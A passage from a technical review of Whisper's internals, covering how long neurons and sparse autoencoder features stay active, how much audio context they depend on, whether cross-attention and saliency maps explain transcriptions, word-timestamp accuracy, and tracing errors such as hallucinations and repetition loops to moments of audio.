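The two-second clips limit what EllenaR's method can find. Each has 100 frames of sound and 1,400 of padding, so a neuron that follows speech for a whole sentence looks the same as one that follows it for two seconds. A neuron that needs a longer stretch of sound to become strongly active may never have done so, and could be one of the ten without a label. Listening to the sound at the peak also can't show whether another sound a second earlier contributed to the activation.

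The labelled neurons reached their peaks in short clips with at most two seconds of speech, so they can respond to these sounds without speech from further away. In a longer recording, distant speech could still raise or lower their values.

### How often sparse autoencoder features are active

Since one neuron can respond to several sounds, some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each frame's vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

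f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec.

Here f(x) lists each feature's strength, x̂ is the reconstructed vector, the W and b terms are learned weights, and σ sets all but the strongest features to zero.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which an average of 50 are active in each frame.

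Aparin and colleagues report the share of frames in which each feature is active, but not how long it stays active at a time. In layers 6 and 7, this share is under 10% for most features and rarely above 50%. The share of clips in which a feature is active at least once ranges from 0 to 100%. A feature can therefore be active at some point in almost every clip but inactive in most frames.

The share of frames in which a feature is active doesn't show how long it stays active at a time. A feature that is active in 10% of a 30-second clip has 150 active frames, which could be one run of three seconds or fifty runs of 60 ms. If the percentages include padded frames, a feature that stays on throughout a seven-second sentence, but not during the padding, is active in only 23% of the frames.

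The average share also depends on the settings of the autoencoder. With 50 of 6,144 features active per frame, the average feature is active for

1,500 × 50 / 6,144 ≈ 12 frames

in a 30-second clip, about a quarter of a second in total. Aparin and colleagues also tried between 25 and 200 active features per frame, and dictionaries four times as large. Across those settings the average would range from 1.5 to 49 frames, although Whisper itself stays the same. So the low shares are partly built into the method and are weak evidence that Whisper's own features are brief.

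Another problem is that the autoencoder chooses active features across the whole clip, keeping the 50 × n strongest values in a clip of n frames. A change in the strength of other features at frame 900 may therefore change whether a weak feature at frame 100 counts as active, even if frame 100's vector stays the same.

A weak feature can also drop below the cut-off for a single frame, which splits one long run into two short ones. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that ignoring one-token gaps in language models increased the average time features stayed active by 10–44%, depending on the layer. A study of durations in Whisper could also ignore single-frame gaps, or use the features' values before the cut-off is applied.

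### Speech sounds, laughter and the edges of words

There is better evidence on when features are active than on how long they stay active. Aparin and colleagues studied features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small. They labeled a feature with a phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words) if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In a test on 1,000 audiobook clips, 92% of frames had at least one active feature with the correct label.

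This is a lenient test, because dozens of features are active in a typical frame and one match is enough. Even so, the result suggests that after 12 layers of attention, information about a speech sound is still present in the frames where the sound occurs, though it doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

Other features respond to non-speech sounds. In Whisper small, Aparin and colleagues found features for laughter in layers 1, 6 and 9, and for sighs and sneezes at various layers from 1 to 7. EllenaR, by contrast, found nothing recognisable in the first two layers of Whisper tiny. The difference might come from the larger model, the sparse autoencoder, or test recordings with many non-speech sounds.

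To find features that mark the beginnings and ends of words, the researchers averaged one-second pieces of spectrogram centred on each feature's active frames. A feature probably marks a beginning if most of the energy comes after the centre, and an end if most comes before it. They found such features in several layers of both Whisper and HuBERT, though the examples they plotted are from HuBERT.

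The researchers count a feature as specialised for speech if it is active in a much larger share of speech than of music or other sounds. When they measure that share in clips, speech features peak at about 13% of all features in the middle layers and fall to a few percent by layer 7. When they measure it in frames, speech features rise from about 2% in layer 6 to 3.5% in layer 7. The researchers suggest that some layers represent speech more locally than others. But a clip counts even if the feature is active in only one frame, so the clip measure doesn't identify features that stay active, and its drop isn't clear evidence that speech features become briefer. The drop could also mean that layer 7's speech features are briefly active in more of the music and noise clips.

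### Features that might stay on

Language, accent, speaker and background noise usually stay the same throughout an utterance, and the encoder represents all of them to some degree. The last two encoder layers of Whisper tiny seem to represent whether the audio contains speech and whether the language is French, based on simple classifiers that EllenaR trained on them. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained simple classifiers on each of the 32 encoder layers of Whisper large-v3. They identified the speaker's accent best at layer 22, with an average accuracy of 97.0%.

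Whisper could represent a lasting property such as an accent with a set of features that are each active for only 60 ms, since a few vowels can be enough to identify an accent. When Aparin and colleagues used their features to classify gender, accent, emotion and background noise, they kept only each feature's highest value in the clip. A feature active for 40 ms therefore counts as much as one active for ten seconds if their highest values are equal.

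*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on predicting hallucinations, discards the timing in another way. It averages each feature over only the frames in which it is active, so a feature with a strength of 3 in two frames gets the same score as one with a strength of 3 in a thousand frames.

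Background noise is the most likely source of features that stay active. In a middle encoder layer of the first large model, Sadov found one feature for broad noise, especially outdoors, and another for the clacking of a keyboard. We would expect these features to stay active as long as the noise continues, although Sadov gives no durations. They wouldn't need much context, since steady noise is audible in every frame. A feature for French would probably need more, because 65 ms of sound is rarely enough to identify a language.

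Some activation curves have no clear beginning or end. *FREUD*, Sadov's tool for plotting activations, comes with notes on several examples from the third encoder layer of Whisper tiny. The value at index 85 of the residual stream alternates between high and low on a scale of about 0.7 seconds (35 frames), but the notes don't explain this pattern.

The position embedding's sine wave at index 85 is far too slow to explain the alternation. In tiny, the wave at index i repeats every 2π × 10,000^(i/191) frames for the first half of the indices, which is about 379 frames, or 7.6 seconds, at index 85. The alternation could instead follow the rhythm of speech, or a layer could have produced a faster wave from the position embeddings at other indices. Shifting the audio in time would distinguish between these, since only a pattern tied to the speech would move with it.

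A method from language models could replace the count of active frames. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measure how much of a feature's signal remains in later vectors. Let p(t) be the strength of the vector at step t along the feature's direction. Then

R(τ) = ( P(τ) − average p ) / ( P(0) − average p ),

where P(τ) is the average of p measured τ steps after a step in which the feature is active. R is 1 if the signal is as strong after τ steps as it was at first, and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. In Whisper, R(3) = 0.5 would mean that half the extra signal remains after 60 ms. Because p comes from the full vector, a feature that drops below the autoencoder's cut-off doesn't suddenly disappear from the measurement.

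In the language models that Luo and colleagues studied, most features were short-lived and a small number lasted much longer. Whisper may have a similar mix, but no one seems to have measured R for its features.

### Brief features that depend on other sounds

Some of the features in Sadov's post are active at moments without speech. One in large-v3 marks silence before speech, and one in the first large model marks a pause after a repeated sound. Another in large-v3 is active in gaps between words, but only where a comma would belong. When Sadov made this feature 100 times stronger, many commas appeared in the transcript.

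A frame in the middle of a silence starts with 65 ms of near-silence, whether or not speech comes next. To mark silence before speech, the encoder would have to use information from later frames, and to mark a pause after a repeated sound, it would need information about both occurrences of the sound. Features that mark these silences are the best candidates so far for features that are active only briefly but depend on audio some distance away.

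The labels only describe what the strongest examples have in common, and the feature may respond to something simpler. For example, a feature could respond to quiet in the first few frames using only the position embedding and the local sound. Because many recordings begin with a short silence, that feature would seem to mark silence before speech. A quiet breath before the first word could have the same effect. People can also describe the same neuron differently. EllenaR labelled neuron 38 in tiny's third layer as a microphone turning on, while the notes to FREUD tentatively link it to the start of an exclamation.

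Automatic labelling is even less suited to such features. Aparin and colleagues cut out a feature's active frames, joined them into two-second pieces and had a captioning model describe the result. The model described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". For a feature that marks silence before speech, the method would remove the speech and leave only the silence.

### Keeping only the audio around the peak

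We can find out how much audio a feature needs by applying the truncation test for effective context to that feature alone, not the whole vector.

Suppose the feature peaks at frame t with a value of a when the encoder has the full recording. We leave the audio within W seconds of that frame in place, replace the rest with silence, run the encoder again, and read the feature's new value at frame t. The surviving share is

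S(W) = a(W) / a,

where a(W) is the new value. Averaging S over many peaks and plotting it for larger and larger windows shows how much context the feature needs. We could define the feature's effective context as the smallest W beyond which S stays above 90%.

The numbers below are invented to show what the results might look like for three features. The first feature responds to an "s", the second to a pause where a comma belongs, and the third to the presence of speech.

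| Audio kept on each side | "s" (active for 60 ms) | Comma pause (active for 60 ms) | Speech present (active for 10 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 85% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.2 s | 95% | 5% | 97% |
| 0.5 s | 98% | 10% | 99% |
| 1 s | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 s | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| 4 s | 100% | 95% | 100% |

In this example, how long a feature stays active does not indicate how much audio it depends on. The "s" and comma features are active for the same time, but the "s" feature needs 0.2 seconds of audio on each side and the comma feature needs 4 seconds. The speech feature stays active more than 150 times as long as either, but needs only 0.1 seconds on each side.

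The comma feature's jump from 35% to 95% suggests that audio between two and four seconds away matters. Restoring the audio on only one side would show whether the relevant part comes before or after the pause, and restoring half a second at a time would locate it more precisely.

The test needs a few controls. Peaks are chosen because the feature's value is unusually high there, so almost any change to the audio will tend to lower it, even if the removed part was irrelevant. Making two copies of each recording with different faint noise, then choosing the peaks in one copy and measuring S in the other, can reduce this bias. Testing frames where the feature is off could also show whether distant speech normally suppresses it.

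Replacing the audio outside the window with silence can itself affect the result, since padding alone can change Whisper's output. Repeating the test with unrelated speech outside the window would show whether the result depends on the replacement audio. For sparse autoencoder features, we should use the value before the cut-off is applied, because the replacement audio could otherwise change which features count as active at frame t without changing that frame's vector.

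No one appears to have published this test for Whisper's neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

### A similar test on DeepSpeech2

The closest published experiment is on DeepSpeech2, an older speech recogniser that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. These layers pass information along the recording in both directions, so each unit can in principle use audio from far away. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) measures how much of that audio the units actually use.

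The researchers cut LibriSpeech recordings into segments of 23 lengths, from 20 ms to 2.48 seconds, with 6,184 segments of each length. They joined the segments of each length in two random orders, so that each segment had different neighbours in the two versions. When a unit depends only on audio within the segment, its value at that moment is the same in both versions. The researchers correlated each unit's values across the two versions and defined its window as the shortest segment length at which the correlation reached 0.75.

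The median window grew from 58 ms in the first layer to 592 ms in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, the medians for the recurrent layers were all between 167 and 204 ms, so the increase with depth came from training. Each window covers both sides of the moment, so 592 ms is about 0.3 seconds each way. Audio outside the window still has some influence, because a correlation of 0.75 leaves roughly a quarter of the variation to the surrounding audio. With longer segments, the correlation rose above 0.9 for 98.9% of units.

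The researchers also slowed the speech down by 20% without changing its pitch, and calculated

adaptation = ( new window / old window − 1 ) / ( new duration / old duration − 1 ).

A unit whose window stays at 500 ms scores 0, and one whose window grows to 600 ms scores 1. The median was 0.19 in the first recurrent layer and 0.84 in the third. So the early layers have a roughly fixed window, while later ones have a longer window when the speaker is slower, as we would expect if those later layers respond to whole speech sounds or words.

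These figures may not hold for Whisper, whose attention heads can link distant frames directly. Keshishian and colleagues leave attention-based models to future work, but their method needs only a unit's values over time, so it would also work for Whisper's features. If Whisper's later layers also adapt to the speed of speech, it would make sense to report a feature's context in words or speech sounds as well as in seconds.

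## From encoder frames to words

For token k, the decoder calculates a probability from the text so far and all 1,500 encoder frames:

p( y(k) | y(1), …, y(k − 1), h(1), …, h(1500) ),

where the y terms are the tokens and the h terms are the vectors from the encoder's last layer. Suppose each of those vectors depended only on audio within half a second of its own frame. A word at second 10 could still depend on a sound at second 3 in two ways. The decoder could attend to frame 150 while it writes the word, or the sound could have determined an earlier word that the decoder then uses to choose the later one.

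The decoder's earlier text can provide context only from audio that comes before the word, because the decoder has not yet written what follows. In Flynn and Ragni's test, the benefit of a later, clear repeat must therefore have come through the encoder or cross-attention. Beam search is a partial exception, since it can choose between candidate transcripts after extending each one.

To test what Whisper tiny's decoder had learned about text alone, EllenaR gave it encoder frames from silent padding, the usual control tokens and one starting word. The decoder's most likely next tokens were ones that commonly follow that word. Some neurons in its first layer also responded to topics, such as food or numbers like "8th" and "20th". The decoder is therefore a weak language model, although OpenAI trained it only on audio with transcripts.

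### Replacing encoder frames

EllenaR also tested which frames the decoder needs for particular words. EllenaR ran the *Hot Ones* clip through tiny's encoder, replaced some output frames with the frames at the same positions from a silent input, and then ran the decoder. The other frames still contained whatever information the encoder had given them from the whole clip.

Overwriting the first 50 frames (one second) removed "hot ones" from the start of the transcript and left the rest unchanged. When frames 150 to 175 were overwritten, the text after the opening words became "The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings". EllenaR lists "hot questions" as the missing words, but "answer" is gone too. Saying all five syllables in that half second would require very fast speech, so "answer" probably began before frame 150. If so, the decoder dropped it even though some of its frames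 survived.

The decoder evidently needed these frames to output "hot questions". If the encoder had stored a usable copy of the words in other frames, the decoder could have recovered them. The decoder also didn't fill the gap by predicting words from the surrounding text, since the remaining sentence is ungrammatical.

However, the replacement frames represent silence, so the decoder may have skipped them as a pause even if neighbouring frames contained traces of the words. *Beyond Transcription* removes components of Whisper by setting their activations to zero, which avoids signalling silence but gives the decoder vectors that did not occur in its training. Frames from unrelated speech could also be used. If the same words disappeared with all three replacements, the silence signal could not be the reason.

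The test also shows only that the frames are necessary. To find out whether they are sufficient, we would keep frames 150 to 175, overwrite all the others, and see whether the decoder still writes "answer hot questions". We would run this test twice, once with no text and once with the correct opening of the sentence supplied. If the words appeared only in the second run, the decoder would need the earlier text as well as the frames. If they appeared in neither, the result would be harder to interpret, because so much apparent silence might make the decoder stop immediately.

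Even if the original frames 150 to 175 were enough to recover the words, this wouldn't show that the words depend only on local audio, because the encoder computed those frames from the whole clip. To test that, we could silence everything except the audio from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, run the encoder, and copy frames 150 to 175 into the encoder output for the full clip. If the decoder still produced the complete sentence, half a second of audio would be enough to encode these words. If it needed the original frames to do so, those frames must contain information from audio further away. EllenaR reports only removal experiments, on one clip with the smallest model.

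### Removing a word's own audio

A much larger experiment removes the sound itself. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the audio of a word or short phrase with silence in 8,927 utterances from audiobooks, TED talks and meetings. They tested Whisper large-v3 and five other speech recognisers. For each word, they calculated

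AEC = average over the word's tokens of log [ p(token | earlier text, original audio) / p(token | earlier text, edited audio) ].

AEC stands for acoustic evidence contribution. The earlier text is always the correct transcript, so only the audio differs between the two probabilities. Raising e to the power of the AEC gives a factor that is easier to read. If a one-token word's probability falls from 0.96 to 0.01, the factor is 96, and the model relied heavily on the word's own sound. If it falls only to 0.60, the factor is 1.6, and the model would still write the word without that sound. The researchers count a factor of 2 or less as weak dependence.

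| Recordings | Whisper's correctly transcribed single words with weak dependence on their own audio |
|---|---|
| TED talks (TED-LIUM) | 36.5% |
| Meetings (AMI) | 37.5% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 35.2% |

For more than a third of the words it got right, Whisper hardly needed the sound at the word's own position. The researchers checked the measure by letting the six models transcribe the edited recordings freely. The models still wrote an average of 76–83% of the correctly transcribed targets in the fifth with the lowest AEC, depending on the type of recording, but only about 1% of those in the fifth with the highest AEC.

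Much of this must come from the decoder's knowledge of text, but some may come from audio just outside the cut. Speakers start shaping the next sound before they finish the current one, so neighbouring words contain traces of the missing one. The researchers also used an automatic aligner to find the word boundaries, and small errors in those boundaries would leave part of a word in place. They say that a low score doesn't mean that a word came from text alone.

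The share could well be higher in ordinary speech. Sailor and colleagues aimed for function words such as "the" and "of" to make up only 15% of their targets, but these words are far more common in ordinary speech and often easy to guess.

In the other direction, the effects were very local. Across the six models, 69.8% of the silenced words lost more than half their probability by this measure, compared with only 1.33% of untouched words at least two words away. This is the best evidence so far that damage to a stretch of audio mainly affects the word spoken there. But it holds only while the earlier text stays correct. In normal use, a model that misses a word has to continue from the wrong text, and this measure leaves out any errors that result.

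### Silencing a grammatical cue

Mohebbi and colleagues separated the effects of audio and text in their 1,000 French recordings. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), the word *les* is the cue to the spelling of *livres*, and Whisper can get it from the audio or from its own transcript. The researchers removed the cue from one or both and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct spelling fell.

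| What they removed | Effect on Whisper's confidence |
|---|---|
| The cue's audio, replaced with silence | Little change |
| The cue's token in the decoder's text, replaced with an "unknown" token | Sharp drop |
| Both | Similar sharp drop |

These results are averages over Whisper base, small and medium. In two comparison recognisers with an encoder but no decoder, silencing the cue lowered confidence considerably. This fits the earlier scores for mixing within the encoder, which were high in a model without a decoder and low in Whisper.

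The second row of the table is more informative. When the researchers blanked the written *les*, Whisper could still have used its sound in the recording to choose the plural, but it mostly didn't. Some of the drop may come from the unknown token itself, which is unusual in the middle of a transcript. Blanking an unrelated word would have shown how much, but the researchers didn't include that condition.

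The final *s* in *livres* depends on the sound of *les*, even if the encoder is completely local and the decoder reads only the frames of the word it is writing. In normal use, Whisper has to recognize the article from the audio in order to write it. If noise made it write *le*, it would probably write *livre* as well. The silencing test doesn't rule out this dependence, because the decoder still received the correct written *les*.

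The experiment covers one kind of grammatical agreement, with a single cue that comes before the ambiguous word. Mohebbi and colleagues also kept only recordings in which every model transcribed both words correctly. Whisper may rely more on other audio when the article is unclear, and this selection would exclude many of those cases.

### Does cross-attention show which audio mattered?

The decoder accesses the encoder's frames through cross-attention, but the cross-attention weights don't necessarily show which audio produced a word. Like self-attention weights, they don't reflect the size of the value vectors. The frames they refer to may also contain information from elsewhere in the audio.

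A saliency map avoids both problems by changing the input and observing the output. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, developed a method for models that write text one token at a time. It divides the spectrogram into small patches of similar energy, sets a random selection of them to zero, and measures how much the probabilities for the next token change. After thousands of repetitions, each patch gets the score

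S = Σ r(n) · (1 − M(n)) / Σ (1 − M(n)),

where r(n) is the change in repetition n, and M(n) is 0 if the patch was missing and 1 if it was present. The score is thus the average change over all the repetitions without that patch. A second map does the same for the earlier tokens, by setting their vectors to zero.

These maps have limits too. Half the patches are usually missing each time, so a score describes a patch's importance in badly damaged speech. Every patch also gets some score, so the user has to choose a cutoff. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) keeps the top 3%, a cutoff chosen by inspecting the maps. SPES also rescales the audio and text maps separately before putting them on a common scale. Fucci and colleagues intend this scale to show the relative importance of sound and text, but the separate rescaling has already removed any difference in the overall size of the two maps' scores.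 The maps are therefore better for finding the important moments in the audio than for deciding whether a word came from the audio at all.

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-attention with two maps, one of the importance of each moment of the input and one of the importance of each encoder output frame. The researchers measured the importance of the frames by zeroing 70% of them at a time. They conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. They attribute the difference, 6.6–16.7%, to mixing within the encoder.

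These percentages are correlations, so "half" overstates how well cross-attention indicates saliency. A correlation of 0.5 between the two means that one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.5² = 0.25), and correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 correspond to 27–56%.

The figure for encoder mixing is the least certain. For English speech in the researchers' smallest model, the correlation was 0.577 with the input map and 0.752 with the encoder output map, a relative difference of

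(0.752 − 0.577) / 0.752 ≈ 23%,

which is outside their own range. The two maps also come from different kinds of damage, patches of sound in one case and whole vectors in the other, and this alone could make one of them more similar to attention. The difference doesn't measure how much information the encoder moved.

A more direct test removed the audio that each method ranked as most important and measured how quickly the transcript got worse. Cross-attention scored 41.2 (higher is better), a saliency map with the same time resolution scored 52.9, and the full saliency map, which also distinguishes between frequencies, scored 91.3. Cross-attention found relevant audio, but less reliably than either saliency map.

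Papi and colleagues tested Conformers, not Whisper. Every layer of a Conformer's encoder combines self-attention with a convolution, which in these models spans 31 frames of 40 ms, or 1.24 seconds. Whisper's encoder has only two convolutions, both at its input, so it could mix information across frames quite differently.

*Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, LEAF-X, with plain cross-attention and other methods on Whisper large-v3. LEAF-X gives more weight to cross-attention heads that focus on a few frames, and to attention that affects the probability of the token. The paper scores how well the audio highlighted by each method overlaps with the word's position in the recording. Plain cross-attention scored 0.63, LEAF-X 0.72, and the best competing method 0.73. These scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.63 doesn't mean that 63%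 of words were in the right place.

This score is also valid only if the relevant audio is where the word is spoken. If Whisper output *livres* because of *les*, an accurate explanation would highlight both words and score lower. Ranjan and colleagues describe LEAF-X as an aid for checking transcripts and don't claim that it proves what caused a word.

### Reading word times from cross-attention

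Software often uses cross-attention for a more modest purpose, to find when each word was spoken. For each token, a program takes the attention weights over the 1,500 frames from a chosen set of heads and averages them. This gives a grid Ā with a row for each token and a column for each frame. Dynamic time warping then finds the best path through the grid from the first token and frame to the last. In the version by Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, the cost of reaching token i at frame j is

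cost(i, j) = lowest cost among the possible previous points − Ā(i, j) / ‖Ā(·, j)‖,

where ‖Ā(·, j)‖ is the length of column j, and a previous point lies one token back, one frame back, or both. High attention lowers the cost, so the path follows the brightest part of the grid. It can only move forwards, and each token therefore gets one unbroken run of frames. Multiplying the first and last frame numbers by 20 ms gives the times.

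Good timestamps are weak evidence that the decoder reads locally, because the alignment path gives each token a single stretch of audio even if a head divides its attention between second 3 and second 10. Selecting heads can also hide non-local reading. Whisper medium's decoder has 384 cross-attention heads, and Yeh and colleagues found that only a few follow the timing of words closely. A program that keeps only those heads ignores any others that read distant frames.

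The choice greatly affects accuracy. The table shows F1, a score that combines missed and false word endings, for Whisper medium on TIMIT, a set of recordings in which people marked the speech sounds by hand. An ending counts as correct if the word is right and the ending is within 50 or 100 ms of the marked one.

| How the program finds word endings | F1 at 50 ms | F1 at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own fixed set of heads | 41.2 | 67.1 |
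| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Ten most focused heads, text supplied letter by letter | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Best single head for each recording, text supplied letter by letter | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 91.0 | 98.0 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner is a separate program that matches a known transcript to its audio. The result in the fourth row comes from a head picked using the correct times, so it shows how much timing information the attention contains, not the accuracy a user could get. Supplying the text letter by letter helps because a letter corresponds to fewer frames than a whole word.

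Pauses make words harder to time because most of Whisper's word tokens begin with a space, and the silence before a word becomes part of that word's token. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024), in *CrisperWhisper*, made the space a separate token and fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 with the new vocabulary. On 200 synthetic recordings with times marked by hand, F1 rose from 74.7 to 84.7. The test accepted errors of up to 200 ms, more than half the length of an average word in the French recordings. *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation* (2025) notes that the tool whisper-timestamped gives a single time between two words, so it can't represent a pause.

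Whisper's own word times are also biased. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that large-v3 places both the beginnings and the ends of words about 150 ms too early on TIMIT. The durations are right to within 16 ms, so the words look plausible but are in the wrong place. The average error was 148 ms, compared with 33.5 ms for CrisperWhisper and 21.8 ms for the Montreal Forced Aligner, which had the correct transcript. An error of 150 ms is seven or eight frames, so anyone who used these times to choose frames for a replacement test would miss a large part of the word.

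The encoder can preserve timing information despite the bias. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) read word times from the three best cross-attention heads of a Whisper version made by the company Scicom. After correcting for the heads' constant delay, the average error on TIMIT was 41.2 ms. Zolkepli then trained the model to output each word's start and end as timestamp tokens, using 47 hours of speech with hand-marked boundaries, and the error fell to 10.5 ms. For comparison, when four people marked word boundaries in the same conversations in an earlier study, their placements differed by 26 ms on average.

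When Zolkepli trained only the decoder, the error was 12.3 ms. Zolkepli takes the 1.8 ms difference as evidence that the encoder has to learn where words begin and end. But training the decoder alone achieved most of the improvement, so the unchanged encoder's frames must already have contained precise timing that the cross-attention weights did not reveal. The training data included other speakers from TIMIT, which probably helped the model match how TIMIT's annotators mark boundaries.

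Frames can carry precise timing even if they also draw on distant audio. A frame can mark the exact end of a word and also contain information about the rest of the sentence, and a decoder trained to find boundaries needs only the timing information.

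## Tracing a transcription error to a moment of audio

Software can timestamp every wrong word in a transcript, but the sound at that time may not have caused the error. An error can be traced to a moment of audio if changing one short stretch would correct it and changing other stretches of the same length would not. This is often the case when a cough obscures a word, but usually not when Whisper repeats a phrase forty times in a row, even though each copy gets its own timestamp.

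### Misheard words and words cut in two

The simplest case is noise over a single word. Sailor and colleagues' silencing test suggests that such noise mostly causes errors in that word. Cut-off words allow a stronger test because the missing sound arrives a moment later in live transcription.

*Simul-Whisper* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) transcribes speech with an unmodified Whisper by adding audio in one-second chunks. The decoder stops once the frame with the most attention is within 12 frames (240 ms) of the end of the audio. Some incomplete words still get through, so the system also uses a small detector. The detector turns each frame of the encoder's output into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. When the total reaches 0.999, it counts one word and subtracts 0.999 from the total. Training adjusted the numbers until the count matched the number of words spoken. If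 the detector counts no word at the end of a chunk, the last word is probably incomplete. The system then deletes that word and tries again with the next chunk.

The table shows how much WER rose compared with transcribing the whole recording at once, averaged over 11 test sets in eight languages.

| Model | Increase without the detector | Increase with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| base | 7.74 points | 7.68 points |
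| small | 4.86 points | 3.23 points |
| medium | 2.83 points | 1.46 points |
| large-v2 | 3.65 points | 2.34 points |

For the medium model, the detector removed about half of the added errors. On clean English audiobooks, it removed most of them. The WER there was 4.36% without the detector, 3.90% with it, and 3.80% for the whole recording. The detector barely helped the base model, and it made the medium model worse on Polish, perhaps because it was trained only on English.

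These corrections are good evidence that the errors had a local cause, since the system changed little besides supplying the rest of the cut word. It also supplied up to a second of later speech, which may have helped correct some words. The researchers observed that errors from a cut word accumulate and affect the whole sentence, so only the first error comes directly from the cut.

### Repetition loops

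*Beyond Transcription* traces repetition loops to parts of the model rather than to moments in the audio. The researchers collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to make Whisper large-v3 repeat itself. They replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a clean recording that caused no repetition. Replacing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and replacing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing just one head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect.

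Cross-attention is the decoder's only access to the audio, so this replacement also removes some of the information about the faulty recording and doesn't rule out bad audio as the trigger. But loops can also occur without bad audio. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the encoder's last layers and passed vectors from around layer 30 of 32 to the decoder. About 60% of samples then produced loops, although the model transcribed the same recordings fluently with the full encoder.

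Decoding settings also affect transcription errors. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper small on speech from people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to articulate. The character error rate was 103.57% when the decoder could write up to 200 tokens for clips averaging 2.4 seconds. Forbidding repeated three-token sequences, using beam search and matching the token limit to the clip's length lowered it by 26 points. The audio and the encoder were the same both times, so the difference cannot be traced to a moment of audio alone.

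Whisper can also write too few repetitions. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested this by joining identical copies of a short recording, with a quarter of a second of silence between them. Whisper large-v3 returned a transcript in 48 of 108 trials, and in those it wrote only about a quarter of the repetitions. A recogniser without a decoder typically got the number right. Each missing repetition has an exact time, but it sounds identical to a copy that Whisper did transcribe, so the sound within the repetition can't explain why it is missing.

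Finding where a loop starts may still be useful. *CAST* (2026) describes a television captioning system that looks for a phrase repeated at least six times in a row. When it finds one, it decodes the audio again with some randomness. If the loop persists, the system estimates when it began, to the nearest second, and splits the audio there. If that fails, it tries other split points until neither half produces a loop. In one test, the system flagged 55 of 9,001 segments. A successful split doesn't prove that the sound at that second caused the loop, because splitting also shortens the input and restarts the decoder.

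### Text invented over silence and noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the results.

They then cut or extended 200 of the recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. When it did hallucinate, the text matched its output for the original recording in only 18–31% of cases. If a particular click or hum had caused "thanks for watching", Whisper should have produced that phrase again at more of these lengths.

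Hallucination rates vary a lot between tests. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 music clips. Zolkepli let the model choose the language, whereas Barański and colleagues set it to English. Zolkepli's explanation is that the decoder was trained to write fluent text, so it writes likely text when the evidence in the audio is weak.

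We can often trace invented text to a stretch of audio even when we can't trace it to a single moment. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after correctly transcribed speech, which raised WER to 104.8%. Removing the non-speech parts with a separate speech detector lowered WER to 8.0% and cut the share of files with a detected hallucination from 21.3% to 0.2%. The non-speech audio was clearly responsible. But if a 20-second hum produces "thank you", there is probably no particular half-second that caused it.

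### Wrong languages and inherited errors

Whisper picks one language for each 30 seconds of audio, and every word in that window depends on the choice. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tested recordings in which people switch languages. Whisper did not transcribe words spoken in the language it had not picked, and in one dataset it usually translated them. In the same study, editing the part of the encoder's vectors that represents language changed both the language Whisper picked and the language of the transcript.

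*CoSE-E* (2026) reports a similar failure in business speech, where Whisper translated the rest of a mixed-language recording into English. For Chinese mixed with English, WER was up to 250 points higher than for speech in one language. A mistranslated word at second 20 may be clearly audible. To find the cause of the error, we would have to identify which audio led Whisper to pick the language, which might be most of the clip.

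An error caused by a mistake earlier in the transcript can be traced to a moment of audio, but that moment is where the earlier word was spoken. If Whisper writes *livre* instead of *livres* because it mistranscribed *les*, we have to correct the article and then trace the article's error to the audio.

The source of an error can also lie outside the current 30 seconds of audio. Whisper can pass the transcript of one segment on to the next, which helps with names and technical terms but also passes on mistakes. *Context-Aware Interleaved Batching for WhisperX* (2026) discusses this trade-off for WhisperX, a tool that drops the earlier text so that it can process segments in parallel. If an error disappears when the decoder no longer receives the previous transcript, its source is probably in that transcript or the audio it came from.

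### When the encoder favours the expected word

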